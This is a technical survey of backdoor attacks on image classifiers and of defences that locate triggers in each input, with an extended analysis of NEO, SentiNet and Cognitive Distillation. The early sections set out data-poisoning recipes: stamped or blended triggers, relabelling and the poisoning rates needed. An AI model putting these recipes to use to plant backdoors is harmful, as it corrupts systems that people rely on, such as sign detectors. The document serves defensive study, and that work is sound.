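# Locating image backdoor triggers by searching each input for the smallest region that decides the prediction

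## Backdoor triggers and the task of finding them in an input

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor attack corrupts the classifier so that it works normally on ordinary pictures but outputs a class chosen by the attacker whenever a picture contains a particular feature. The feature is called the backdoor trigger, and the chosen class is called the target class. A common example is a traffic-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

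Defenders can clean the training data, repair the trained network, or check each image as it arrives. One family of image checks searches each image for the smallest region or pattern that decides the classifier's prediction. In a clean photograph of a dog, this should be a good part of the dog, whereas in an image with a trigger it should be the trigger or part of it. NEO searches by covering regions with a plain patch, and Cognitive Distillation by learning a mask over the pixels.

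### How a backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the basic recipe. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies the target class as their label, and adds them to the training set. Then the attacker trains the network. The objective can stay the same as in honest training. In the notation of Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, the trainer minimises

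Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x̃), ỹ),

where f is the network, L is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, the first sum runs over clean images x with true labels y, and the second runs over stamped images x̃ with the attacker's labels ỹ. The stamped copies may show anything at all, and the stamp is the one thing that reliably goes with their label, so the network learns the stamp.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean digits, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, which was 99.5% accurate. On digits with the bright pixel, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. A traffic-sign detector was slightly harder to corrupt. With a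 yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, it classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

These figures show why a good score on clean data is not reassuring. In the scenario Gu and colleagues considered, a user outsources training and accepts the returned network if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. Those images do not contain the trigger, so the test does not measure how the network responds to it, and adding more clean images would not change that.

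### Families of trigger

The bright pixel and the yellow square are patch triggers, which change only a small area of the image. Other attackers spread the trigger over the whole image, often to make it harder to notice. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) blended a pattern k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the original image x. The triggered image is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where α sets the strength of the trigger. An attacker can use a small α in the training set, where people might inspect the images, and a larger one at test time, when the trigger works better. Against a face recogniser with around 600,000 training images, 115 blended images could be enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time.

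In the SIG attack, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*) added a sine wave, v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf/m), to each row i of the image, where j is the column, m the number of columns, f the number of cycles across the picture and Δ the strength. On traffic signs 32 pixels wide they trained with f = 6 and Δ = 20, which gives six faint vertical bands. The attack alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so someone who compares pictures with labels finds nothing wrong. Leaving the labels correct requires poisoning more images. In their digit experiments the attack weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target class's training images carried the signal.

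Some attacks add no pattern. WaNet applies a slight geometric warp that people can hardly see, and the Nashville attack applies the Instagram filter of that name, changing the style of the whole image. In the Input-Aware attack, a second network generates a different trigger for every picture. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, tested their defence on all of these. They call the last one Dynamic and group it with the attacks that use small patches or scattered pixels, so a trigger can differ from picture to picture without covering the whole image. The area a trigger covers affects whether a defender can cut it out, and its consistency across pictures affects whether the defender can expect it to work when moved to another one.

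Much of the work on searching inputs concentrates on patches. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, defend that choice by arguing that distance, viewing angle and lighting easily destroy a subtle trigger before a camera records it, while a sticker survives. This argument is fair for road signs but weaker where the attacker can upload an image file and so control every pixel.

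### What the defender has and wants

At run time, the defender has a network that someone else trained, or that the defender trained on data someone else could have altered. Any incoming image might carry a trigger, and the defender does not know what the trigger looks like, which class it leads to, or whether the network has a backdoor at all. Guo and colleagues describe a user who can see each input and the network's output, and who can also run the network on some clean images. In practice, the defender uses the clean images both as a baseline for normal behaviour and to test suspected triggers.

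Defenders differ in how much access they have to the network. With query access, a defender can only submit images and read the network's answers. With full access, the defender can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a pixel or a value inside the network changed slightly. Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, designed NEO for query access, reasoning that the people most exposed to backdoors are those without the skill or computing power to train their own models. Cognitive Distillation needs full access because it learns its mask by gradient descent.

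The defender may want to know whether a picture contains a trigger, where the trigger is, or what the correct label is, and a method that provides one of these may not provide the others. STRIP blends the incoming picture with several clean ones and checks how much the network's predictions vary. If they stay the same, a trigger is probably overriding the content, but STRIP does not locate the trigger or correct the label. Februus removes the most influential region from every picture and uses a generative network to repaint the hole, so it returns a label without first deciding whether the picture was triggered. Zhou and colleagues object that this harms clean pictures when the repainting goes wrong.

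Location is the most useful of the three for later work. Zhou and colleagues use the extracted trigger to retrain the network until it stops responding to the trigger, and Udeshi and colleagues show the trigger to the user as evidence. They also cover the trigger with a patch and take the network's new answer as the correct label.

### The saliency route, and why one might search instead

One way to find the region is to compute it from gradients. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) starts with Grad-CAM, a standard tool for explaining image classifiers. Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each feature map in a late layer of the network, adds up the maps weighted by that sensitivity, and keeps the positive part. The result is a saliency map, a coarse heat map of the regions that pushed the network towards its prediction. SentiNet keeps the areas where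 the map exceeds 15% of its maximum. These areas may include the real object as well as the trigger, so SentiNet also makes heat maps for other classes that parts of the image suggest, and subtracts the overlap to produce further candidate regions.

SentiNet then pastes the suspected region onto clean images and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspicious image's class. A large region could cause mistakes just by hiding what lies under it, so SentiNet also pastes a noise-filled region of the same shape and records the network's confidence. A trigger should make the network misclassify many images, while its noise-filled copy should have little effect. SentiNet fits a curve to clean images' results on these two measures and flags images that fall too far outside it.

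The weak point is the 15% threshold, because a threshold on a heat map sets the size of the region before anyone has checked whether a region of that size drives the prediction. Suppose a strip of five cells has heat 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trigger covers the first three. A threshold of 0.15 keeps four cells, including a clean one. A threshold of 0.7 keeps two and misses part of the trigger. A threshold of 0.4 keeps exactly the trigger, but only for this strip, and the defender cannot know the right threshold in advance. Zhou and colleagues make this argument against Februus in particular, and add that Grad-CAM at a fixed threshold does not always pick out the whole influential object.

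Low heat-map resolution is a further problem, because coarser masks are more likely to include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger. SentiNet did worst on the poisoned traffic-sign detector from *BadNets*. Chou and colleagues attributed this to the heat map, which they had to compute from a 12 × 12 grid instead of the 16 × 16 grid of their face-recognition network.

A search determines the size of the region. The defender repeatedly alters the image, runs the network and checks how the prediction changes, working towards the smallest region that accounts for the prediction. A search that works by covering regions needs no gradients. However, searching requires many runs of the network for each image. The two approaches can also be combined. Zhou and colleagues use Grad-CAM, thresholded at 0.7, to choose roughly where to look, and then use an evolutionary algorithm to find the boundary.

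The threshold problem probably matters less for the verdict than for the other outputs. On a face-recognition network with a small square trigger, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the successful attacks despite its rough regions, since a trigger with some background attached can still fool the network when pasted onto other images. An accurate outline is more useful to a defender who wants to retrain the network on the extracted trigger, or to cover the trigger and keep the rest of the picture.

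### Testing the model instead of the input

Per-input search differs from trigger reconstruction, whose classic example is Neural Cleanse. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign clean images to that class. In a backdoored network, the target class should need an unusually small change because the attacker has built a shortcut to it. The outlier identifies the target class, and the change serves as an estimate of the trigger.

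*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea inside the network. For each class, the method computes the smallest shift in the layer just before the final decision that moves all the clean examples into that class, then flags the class whose shift is abnormally small.

Both procedures can run before deployment, without any triggered pictures, and flag classes that look like targets. They do not tell the defender whether a new picture carries a trigger. Per-input search does, but it finds nothing until a triggered picture arrives. Its computation grows with the number of pictures, while that of the other two procedures grows with the number of classes. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that reconstruction has trouble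 with attacks like Input-Aware because there is no single reusable trigger to reconstruct.

### Measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues leave out images whose true class is already the target, because otherwise a trigger that does nothing would have a 10% success rate on a perfect classifier with ten equally common classes.

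A detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. The true positive rate depends on whether triggered inputs that fail to fool the network are counted. In the traffic-sign test, Chou and colleagues put the trigger on 145 stop signs, of which 134 fooled the network. SentiNet flagged 114 of those 134, a true positive rate of 85% that excludes the 11 triggered signs that did not fool the network. It also flagged 19 of 145 clean signs, a false positive rate of 13.1%. Huang and colleagues report a "true rejection rate", which they define as the proportion of triggered samples among those the detector flagged. Statisticians would call this precision.

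Both rates depend on the detection threshold the defender chooses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

Suppose three triggered pictures receive suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean ones receive 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered picture scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a triggered and a clean picture (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three triggered pictures and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm and still catches two triggered pictures, but doesn't change the AUROC.

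A detector with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms if triggered pictures are rare. If 10 pictures in a stream of 10,000 carried a trigger, a detector with SentiNet's rates on traffic signs would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms.

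## Choosing the question and the fill: what to remove and what to put in its place

Before searching, the defender has to define what it means for a region to decide a prediction. A deletion test checks whether the region is necessary by covering it and seeing whether the network outputs a different class. A preservation test checks whether the region is sufficient by covering everything else and seeing whether the class stays the same. On a stop sign with one yellow sticker, both tests should identify the sticker, but on other pictures they can disagree.

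The defender also has to choose a fill, the value that replaces the removed pixels, because a network needs a number for every pixel.

### The two tests as optimization problems

Both tests come from research on explaining ordinary classifiers. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wrote them in terms of a mask m, an array with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the fill. If x is the image and φ the fill, the altered image is

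x′ = m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙φ,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Let f_c(x′) be the network's score for class c. In the deletion problem, the defender chooses m to minimise

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x′).

The term ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much of the image the mask removes, so the total is small when removing a little makes the score for c collapse. In the preservation problem, the defender minimises

λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x′),

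which is small when little of the image remains and the score for c is still high. The number λ sets the price of a pixel. Dabkowski and Gal, working in parallel, called the two answers the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. Their paper, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), looks for one mask that does well on both.

The trouble with these formulas is λ. A number of pixels and a class score have no common unit, so a different λ gives a region of a different size, and nothing in the formula identifies the right one. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi fixed the area instead. For each area a, they found the mask m_a that gave the highest score. They then took the smallest area whose score reached a chosen level Φ₀, usually the score of the untouched image:

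a* = min{a : f_c(x′ with mask m_a) ≥ Φ₀}.

On a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Removing the most effective 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole picture. A typical patch trigger is much smaller than either of these regions.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, solved the preservation problem without gradients. They define a sufficient input subset as a set of pixels that keeps the score above a threshold τ when the fill replaces all the others, and that contains no smaller set that does the same. To find one, they remove pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least, until none are left. Then they put pixels back in reverse order until the score passes τ. The result is only approximately minimal. No single pixel can be dropped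 from it, but a smaller combination of its pixels might still work. The method needs only query access, but the removal stage for one subset of a 32 × 32 image takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 runs of the network.

Cognitive Distillation is a preservation test. Its objective requires the network's whole output on the masked image to match its output on the original, so it needs no class c. Huang and colleagues count this as an advantage over a deletion objective, which needs a class in advance. The advantage seems modest for a defender at run time, who can use whatever class the network has just predicted. Huang and colleagues also compare their objective with those of Fong and Vedaldi, Neural Cleanse and LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. Their comparison prints the deletion objective with the loss for class c minimised, which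 would keep the score for c high. Leaving the image whole would nearly minimise that objective, so Fong and Vedaldi's own formula is the one to use.

### Two copies of one trigger

Suppose a defender divides a picture of a stop sign into a 4 × 4 grid. The attacker has put identical yellow stickers in the bottom-left and bottom-right cells, and the backdoored network outputs "speed limit" if at least one is visible.

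When the defender covers either the bottom-left or the bottom-right cell, the other sticker remains and the network still outputs "speed limit". Covering any other cell leaves both stickers visible. All 16 deletions leave the prediction unchanged, so the picture looks clean. A larger rectangle would work, but it would have to cover at least the whole bottom row. Trying every pair of cells would also work, but there are 120 pairs, and the defender doesn't know how many stickers there are.

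The preservation test avoids this difficulty. When the defender keeps only the bottom-left cell, the network outputs "speed limit", so the sufficient region is one cell out of 16. Carter and colleagues consider the general case where the score is the maximum of several functions, each depending on a separate group of pixels. Their procedure finds one group, covers it with the fill and searches again until the remaining pixels no longer support the decision, so it returns every copy of the trigger.

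The same thing happens without an attacker. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of several seals in which the smallest sufficient region contains part of one seal's face, with whiskers, and the network classifies that region as a seal with over 90% confidence. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to remove all the seals.

NEO is a deletion test that uses a single blocker, so it should have trouble with an image that contains two copies of the trigger. Udeshi and colleagues trained networks with two different triggers for the same class, but they do not describe putting both in one image.

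When a trigger has two parts and the network needs both, the deletion test can succeed by covering one cell, while the preservation test must keep two. The deleted cell contains only half the trigger, so pasting it onto clean pictures would not activate the backdoor. A defender who wants to reuse the trigger would need the region found by the preservation test. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also describe a hybrid, which maximises the score of the kept region minus the score of everything outside it. If a picture has two stickers that each work alone, the hybrid favours keeping both, since leaving one outside would keep the outside score high.

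### Small sufficient regions in clean pictures

A preservation test can detect triggers only if the smallest sufficient region is larger in clean pictures, and in some it is not. Dabkowski and Gal point out that if polar bears are the only animals photographed in snow, a classifier can get every polar bear right by detecting snow. A patch of snow might then be sufficient on its own. Fong and Vedaldi found that the essential part of an ordinary photograph of chocolate sauce was the spoon. Networks learn these unplanted associations for the same reason they learn triggers.

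Huang and colleagues used this to look for bias in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained a classifier for each attribute and picked out the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks. Then they checked which other attributes were unusually common among those pictures, using the score

s = (P_small − P_all) / max(P_all, 1 − P_all),

where P_small is an attribute's share among the selected pictures and P_all its share in the whole dataset. If 15% of all faces were blond and 90% of the selected ones were, the score would be 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. For the gender classifier, the strongest positive attributes were blond hair and heavy makeup, which matches a known bias in the dataset.

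For someone looking for backdoors, those faces would be false alarms. A small region is good evidence that the network relies on very little of the picture, but weaker evidence that an attacker arranged this. Huang and colleagues recommend examining pictures with small masks even when the dataset contains no backdoor. That is sensible for a person cleaning a dataset, but less practical for a system that has to accept or reject each picture immediately.

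### What to put in the hole

Any fill can add evidence of its own. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which might resemble grass and so raise the network's score for "giraffe". The fill can also fail by resembling what the defender wanted to remove.

Black is the simplest choice, since it only requires multiplying the image by the mask. If the software first subtracts the dataset's average colour from every image, though, zero is the average colour rather than black. The defence in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) puts a black square over the most influential point of a heat map, and assumes that the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. But a black fill does nothing to a black trigger, and attackers do use black triggers. In *Color Matters* (2026), black sunglasses and face masks were very effective triggers for some target classes.

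A black fill causes a subtler problem when the defender learns the mask. If a pixel has value 0, the altered pixel is m·0 + (1 − m)·0 = 0 whatever the mask's value, so keeping the pixel and removing it give the same image. Because the objective penalises the size of the mask, the search always drops the pixel. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small trigger made of black and white squares, where the mask kept only the white pixels. It also dropped the dark parts of a horse and a peacock in clean pictures.

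An average colour is a less extreme fill than black. Carter and colleagues replace each missing pixel with its average value over the dataset, reasoning that an average input should not lead to any noteworthy decision. They found that zeros disturbed predictions more than averages did. But a trigger close to the average colour would survive this fill, just as a black trigger would survive a black one. The average colour of a single image can also be a colour that appears nowhere in it. For example, suppose a picture has 50 red pixels at (200, 30, 30), 35 white ones at (240, 240, 240) and 15 dark green ones at (40, 80, 40), where the numbers give the red, green and blue values. Its average is (190, 111, 105), a dusty pink.

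NEO uses the dominant colour instead. It sorts the pixels into three groups of similar colour using k-means clustering (k = 3), then gives the blocker the colour at the centre of the largest group. In the example above, that colour would be red, so a blocker placed on the red part of the sign would blend in.

Udeshi and colleagues chose the image's dominant colour as the fill because a blocker of the trigger's own colour would leave the picture unchanged, and they argue that a small trigger is unlikely to have the dominant colour. They have support from *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019), which argues that attackers usually choose triggers that look unlike the rest of the data because those work better. But a small trigger can still match its surroundings. On a yellow warning sign, NEO would cover a yellow sticker with yellow. The dominant colour can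 also be wrong for the place it covers. In a portrait taken against a black wall, the blocker could put a black patch on someone's cheek.

To test covering the trigger with the dominant colour, Udeshi and colleagues compared colour histograms, which count how much of each colour an image contains. For 97.67% of the face images, the repaired image's histogram was closer to the clean original's than the triggered image's was. They didn't test black or the average colour this way, so the result doesn't show that the dominant colour is a better fill.

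At each optimization step, Cognitive Distillation draws a random value for each colour channel and fills all the removed pixels with the resulting colour, rather than giving each pixel its own noise. A black pixel then becomes (1 − m)·δ, where m is its mask value and δ is the random value, so only m = 1 reliably keeps it black. When Huang and colleagues switched from the black fill to this one, the mask recovered the black squares of the trigger and the dark parts of the animals. They support the switch with example masks but don't report how much it improved detection.

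The random colour will sometimes be close to the trigger's colour. If each channel ranges from 0 to 1, a draw falls within 0.1 of a given mid-range colour on all three channels about 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues ran 100 steps per image in their main experiments, so this would happen less than once per image on average, and the other steps would correct for it. But random colours also change the objective from step to step, and two runs on the same image can give slightly different masks.

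Some defenders use the picture itself to make the fill. Fong and Vedaldi preferred blurring because it doesn't introduce sharp edges. However, Dabkowski and Gal note that blurring removes little from images with mostly broad, smooth features, such as a seashore. It would also remove little from a large plain sticker, which would still be a patch of roughly the same colour. Other defences, such as Februus, generate plausible new pixels. *Mask and Restore* (2023) does this with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct missing parts of images.

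### When the fill changes the prediction by itself

A network learns from whole photographs, and a photograph with a flat rectangle in it is unlike most of them. Udeshi and colleagues say a blocker might change the prediction on a clean picture because it hides something important or because its colour is wrong for the image. In their tests, the blocker alone changed the prediction on 15 of 450 clean traffic-sign images (3.3%) and 39 of 450 clean faces (8.7%). These counts don't separate the two reasons, but covering the same region with several different fills could. If only one fill changes the prediction, the cause is more likely to be that fill than the loss of what it hides.

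A learned mask is riskier than a plain rectangle because the optimizer can shape it into patterns that fool the network. Fong and Vedaldi found that their masks sometimes did this by adding swirls along the rim of a cup or sharp marks in the sky beside a pole, instead of hiding the object. Such artefacts were easier to produce with constant and noise fills than with blur, because those fills allow strong contrasts. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that made almost invisible changes to a photograph of a tabby cat, yet the network no longer recognised the cat.

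The usual remedy is to restrict the mask. Fong and Vedaldi penalise differences between neighbouring mask values, learn the mask at low resolution before enlarging it, and shift the image slightly at random so that the result cannot depend on exact pixel positions. Varying the fill also helps. When training a network to produce masks, Dabkowski and Gal drew a new fill every time, using a heavy blur half the time and a random colour with added noise the rest of the time. They reported that this greatly improved the masks.

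The preservation test takes the picture much further from the training data than the deletion test does. With a 3 × 3 trigger in a 32 × 32 image, a perfect deletion changes 9 of the 1,024 pixels, while a perfect preservation changes the other 1,015 and leaves the network to classify a tiny square on a flat background. This may not matter much for a trigger, since the network learned to respond to the trigger regardless of its surroundings. The network did not learn to recognize clean objects that way, so a clean picture may need a larger kept region, partly to counteract the strange background. This difference in size probably helps detection.

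The fill can also cause a false alarm. Every network assigns some class to a blank image. If that class is "bird", then for a clean picture of a bird the smallest region that keeps the class is no region at all, so the picture looks even more suspicious than one with a trigger. Carter and colleagues' method returns no subset when the fill alone is enough to reach the decision, so the defender can recognise the case. Cognitive Distillation reduces the problem by comparing the network's full output instead of only the top class, because a blank image is much less likely to match the full output.

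## Covering regions one at a time: NEO

NEO combines a deletion test with a transplant test. It covers part of an image with a plain square, called the trigger blocker. If the network's prediction changes, NEO pastes the covered pixels onto clean images, much as SentiNet does, and counts how many of their predictions change. Besides query access, the defender needs some clean images of known class, a blocker size and a threshold for the count.

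### Searching one image

Udeshi and colleagues explain NEO with an image whose predicted class changes from 7 to 2 when the method covers part of it. For example, a digit classifier might have a backdoor that makes it output 7 whenever a small mark sits in the bottom right corner. The classifier would then label a handwritten 2 with that mark as a 7.

NEO gives the blocker the image's dominant colour, places it at a random position and runs the network. It does this N times (N = 400 in the experiments). The network outputs 7 as long as the mark is visible and 2 when the blocker lands on it. NEO saves each position where the output is no longer 7 as a candidate.

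Clean images can produce candidates as well, because the blocker may hide something important. NEO therefore runs the transplant test on each candidate:

1. Note the class that the network gave with the blocker in place, here 2.
2. Draw k clean training images of that class at random.
3. Copy the pixels that the blocker covered and paste them at the same position on each of the k images.
4. Run the network on the k altered images and count how many change class.
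5. If the share that changes is above a threshold, Λ_T, accept the candidate as a trigger.

In the example, the k images are handwritten 2s, the pasted pixels contain the mark, and the network should classify most of the 2s as 7s. NEO stops at the first candidate that passes and returns 2 as the corrected label. If no candidate passes, it keeps the network's original label.

The copied region is as large as the blocker, so it usually includes some background. If an 8 × 8 blocker covers a 4 × 4 trigger, 48 of the 64 copied pixels are background. Udeshi and colleagues call this copying "reconstructing" the trigger, and the copy is good enough to show a user what to look for.

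Taking the k images from the class predicted with the blocker in place helps against a source-specific backdoor, one that works only on pictures from a particular class. If the attacker's mark affects only 2s, pasting it on a mixture of digits would change few predictions, but pasting it on 2s should change most. In a test with such backdoors, NEO detected all 100 triggered digits and 91 of 100 triggered pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 backdoor was only partly source-specific, since it also worked on 47% of pictures from the other classes. Udeshi and colleagues describe sampling from one class as a modification for this attack, and say that NEO otherwise samples from all classes. But the pseudocode samples from one class even in their 2019 version, which doesn't test this attack.

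The prose and the pseudocode differ in a second way, which affects false alarms. In the prose, the test counts only changes to the suspicious image's original class, 7 in the example, while the pseudocode counts a change to any class. Suppose NEO pastes a patch of forehead from a clean face onto ten other faces, and six of them change to six different wrong people. The share is 60% under the pseudocode's rule, above the 47.5% threshold used for faces, but zero under the rule in the prose. A real trigger should pass either way, because it sends nearly every image to one class. The stricter rule in the prose seems better, especially for a network with thousands of classes, but it is unclear from the reported results which one the software used.

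### Reusing the position

NEO runs the full search only until it finds a trigger. It then stores the trigger's position and, for each later image, places one blocker there, coloured to suit that image. If the predicted class doesn't change, NEO keeps the network's answer. Otherwise, it runs the transplant test once and either flags and relabels the image or restores the original answer.

This saves nearly all the work. If the search misses the trigger in one image, NEO searches the next, and a single success is enough for the rest of the stream. After the first confirmation, however, NEO never searches again, so its later results depend on the trigger staying in one place and on that confirmation having been right.

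### Setting the threshold

To choose Λ_T, the defender measures how often harmless pixels change a prediction. The procedure takes a random clean image, crops a random piece the size of the blocker, pastes it onto 1,000 other clean images and records the share r that change class. After ten rounds the defender averages the ten values of r to get R_av, and picks a threshold for which

1 − R_av > Λ_T ≫ R_av,

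where ≫ means "far above".

This gives only a range of values. If R_av were 0.05, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would all qualify. Udeshi and colleagues used 0.8 for traffic signs, 0.9 for digits and 0.475 for faces, and concede that the procedure cannot identify the best value. They don't explain why they chose 0.475.

The average can also be low when a few crops have a high r. If nine of the ten crops change the prediction on 2% of the images and the tenth does so on 85%, R_av is (9 × 0.02 + 0.85)/10 = 0.103, and a threshold of 0.8 satisfies the rule. Yet one random crop in ten would pass the transplant test. A defender worried about false alarms would do better to look at the highest values of r than at their mean.

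### The odds of hitting the trigger

Random placement works well for some trigger positions and badly for others. For example, suppose a 32 × 32 image contains a 4 × 4 trigger, and an 8 × 8 blocker has to stay inside the image. The blocker's top left corner can be in any of 25 rows and 25 columns, so there are 625 possible placements. Assume for now that the blocker has to cover the whole trigger.

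If the trigger is in the middle of the image, the blocker can take five horizontal and five vertical positions and still cover it, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 good positions. If the trigger is flush in a corner, only one position covers it. With g good positions, the probability that 400 independent tries all miss is (1 − g/625)^400.

| Where the trigger is | Good positions | Average tries needed | Chance that 400 tries miss |
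|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the image | 25 | 25 | practically 0 |
| Against one edge | 5 | 125 | 4% |
| One pixel in from a corner | 4 | 156 | 8% |
| Flush in a corner | 1 | 625 | 53% |

Attackers often put triggers in corners, as with the bright pixel in *BadNets*. Udeshi and colleagues argue that triggers near the edge are easier to detect in digit images because the digit occupies the centre. The class change is easier to detect, since a blocker in the corner hides none of the digit, but a trigger there is also harder to cover with the blocker.

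They also state, without deriving the figure, that the blocker needs 100 tries on average to "almost fully cover" a trigger occupying up to 10% of the image. They treat 100 as an upper bound on N, but an average isn't an upper bound. If each try succeeds with probability 1/100, all 100 tries miss 37% of the time, and all 400 miss 1.8% of the time. So 400 is a reasonable choice if the average of 100 is right. In the 32 × 32 example, that average is too high for a trigger in the middle of the image and too low for one in the corner.

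The blocker may not have to cover the whole trigger. Suppose the backdoor activates whenever at least nine of the trigger's 16 pixels are visible. Hiding eight is then enough to deactivate it, and the blocker does so at six positions around the corner. At two of these, it hides exactly eight pixels, so the copied region contains too few to pass the transplant test. The other four positions pass both tests, which lowers the chance that 400 tries all miss from 53% to 8%. Partial cover thus helps less with confirming a trigger than with finding a candidate. If the backdoor requires nearly the whole trigger, the copied piece will probably fail the transplant test, and if a small fragment is enough, the visible part may keep the backdoor active.

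Reusing positions makes the worst case less severe. With a 53% chance of missing a corner trigger in each image, NEO would miss about 1.1 triggered images on average before its first success, and could then handle the rest. This loss is small over a long stream, but it matters in a system where one triggered image is enough to do the damage.

A regular grid would do better than random placement here. If the blocker's top left corner takes only the rows and columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 24, at least one of the 36 placements fully covers any possible 4 × 4 trigger. That is under a tenth of the 400 random tries. The spacing works only because the example assumes a trigger of 4 × 4 or smaller. For each possible location of an 8 × 8 trigger, only one of the 625 blocker positions covers it fully, so the grid would have to include all of them.

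NEO has the same difficulty with its blocker, since the defender has to choose its size in advance. A blocker that is too small leaves part of the trigger visible, and one that is too large hides more of the real object and creates more false candidates.

### Results on three networks

Udeshi and colleagues tested three backdoored networks: the traffic-sign detector from *BadNets*, a digit classifier they trained themselves using the BadNets recipe, and a face recogniser that the creators of the Trojan attack had poisoned. For each network, they made a stream of 500 images and put the trigger on 50 of them at random places in the stream. The table shows how many images changed class under the blocker and how many of those also passed the transplant test.

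| Network | Λ_T | Triggered, class changed | Triggered, confirmed | Clean, class changed | Clean, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.8 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 38 (76%) | 15 of 450 (3.3%) | 8 (1.8%) |
| Faces | 0.475 | 43 of 50 (86%) | 43 (86%) | 39 of 450 (8.7%) | 0 |
| Digits | 0.9 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The transplant test helped most on the faces, where it cleared all 39 clean images and no triggered ones. On the traffic signs, it cleared seven of 15 clean images and wrongly cleared two triggered ones.

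With only 50 triggered images per network, the detection rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 86% on traffic signs and from 74% to 93% on faces, so the test can't show that faces are easier. Even detecting all 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93%. The false positive rates are more certain because there were 450 clean images. The interval for traffic signs is about 0.9% to 3.5%, and the true rate for the other two networks could be as high as 0.8%. The detection intervals also treat the 50 triggered images as independent trials, but NEO had to find the trigger position only once in each stream, so each network gave one successful search and a few dozen checks at the position it found.

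Some of the missed images were probably harmless. For the faces, Udeshi and colleagues compare the labels of the images in the stream with the network's labels for clean versions of the same images. They use the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. It was 0.835 before NEO and 0.984 after. For two sets of 500 image-and-label pairs, those values correspond to 45 differing labels before and four after, so the trigger had changed the label on only 45 of the 50 triggered faces. Covering the trigger on the other five would probably not change the label either, which could account for five of NEO's seven misses. The traffic-sign trigger, a yellow square, also failed on some images. In a separate test on 547 stop signs, it produced "speed limit" 458 times, or 84%, so a detector that looks for a change of class was unlikely to flag all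 50 signs.

On the digits, NEO's corrected labels matched the clean labels exactly. On the traffic signs, the Jaccard index rose from 0.76 to 0.91 for stop signs and from 0.71 to 0.88 for speed-limit signs.

The test on 547 stop signs shows the relabelling more clearly, since every image carried a trigger. The detector recognised 504 of the signs (92.1%) when the trigger was absent.

| Trigger on the sign | Correct with trigger | Correct after NEO |
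|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 5.5% | 74.2% |
| Flower | 1.8% | 81.0% |
| Bomb | 2.9% | 76.1% |

Udeshi and colleagues summarise the loss as about 11 percentage points compared with clean signs, but that figure is for the flower, the best of the three triggers. The loss is 16 points for the bomb and 18 for the yellow square. On 2,622 triggered faces, NEO raised accuracy from 6.4% to 73.6%, close to the 74.9% that the network scores on clean faces.

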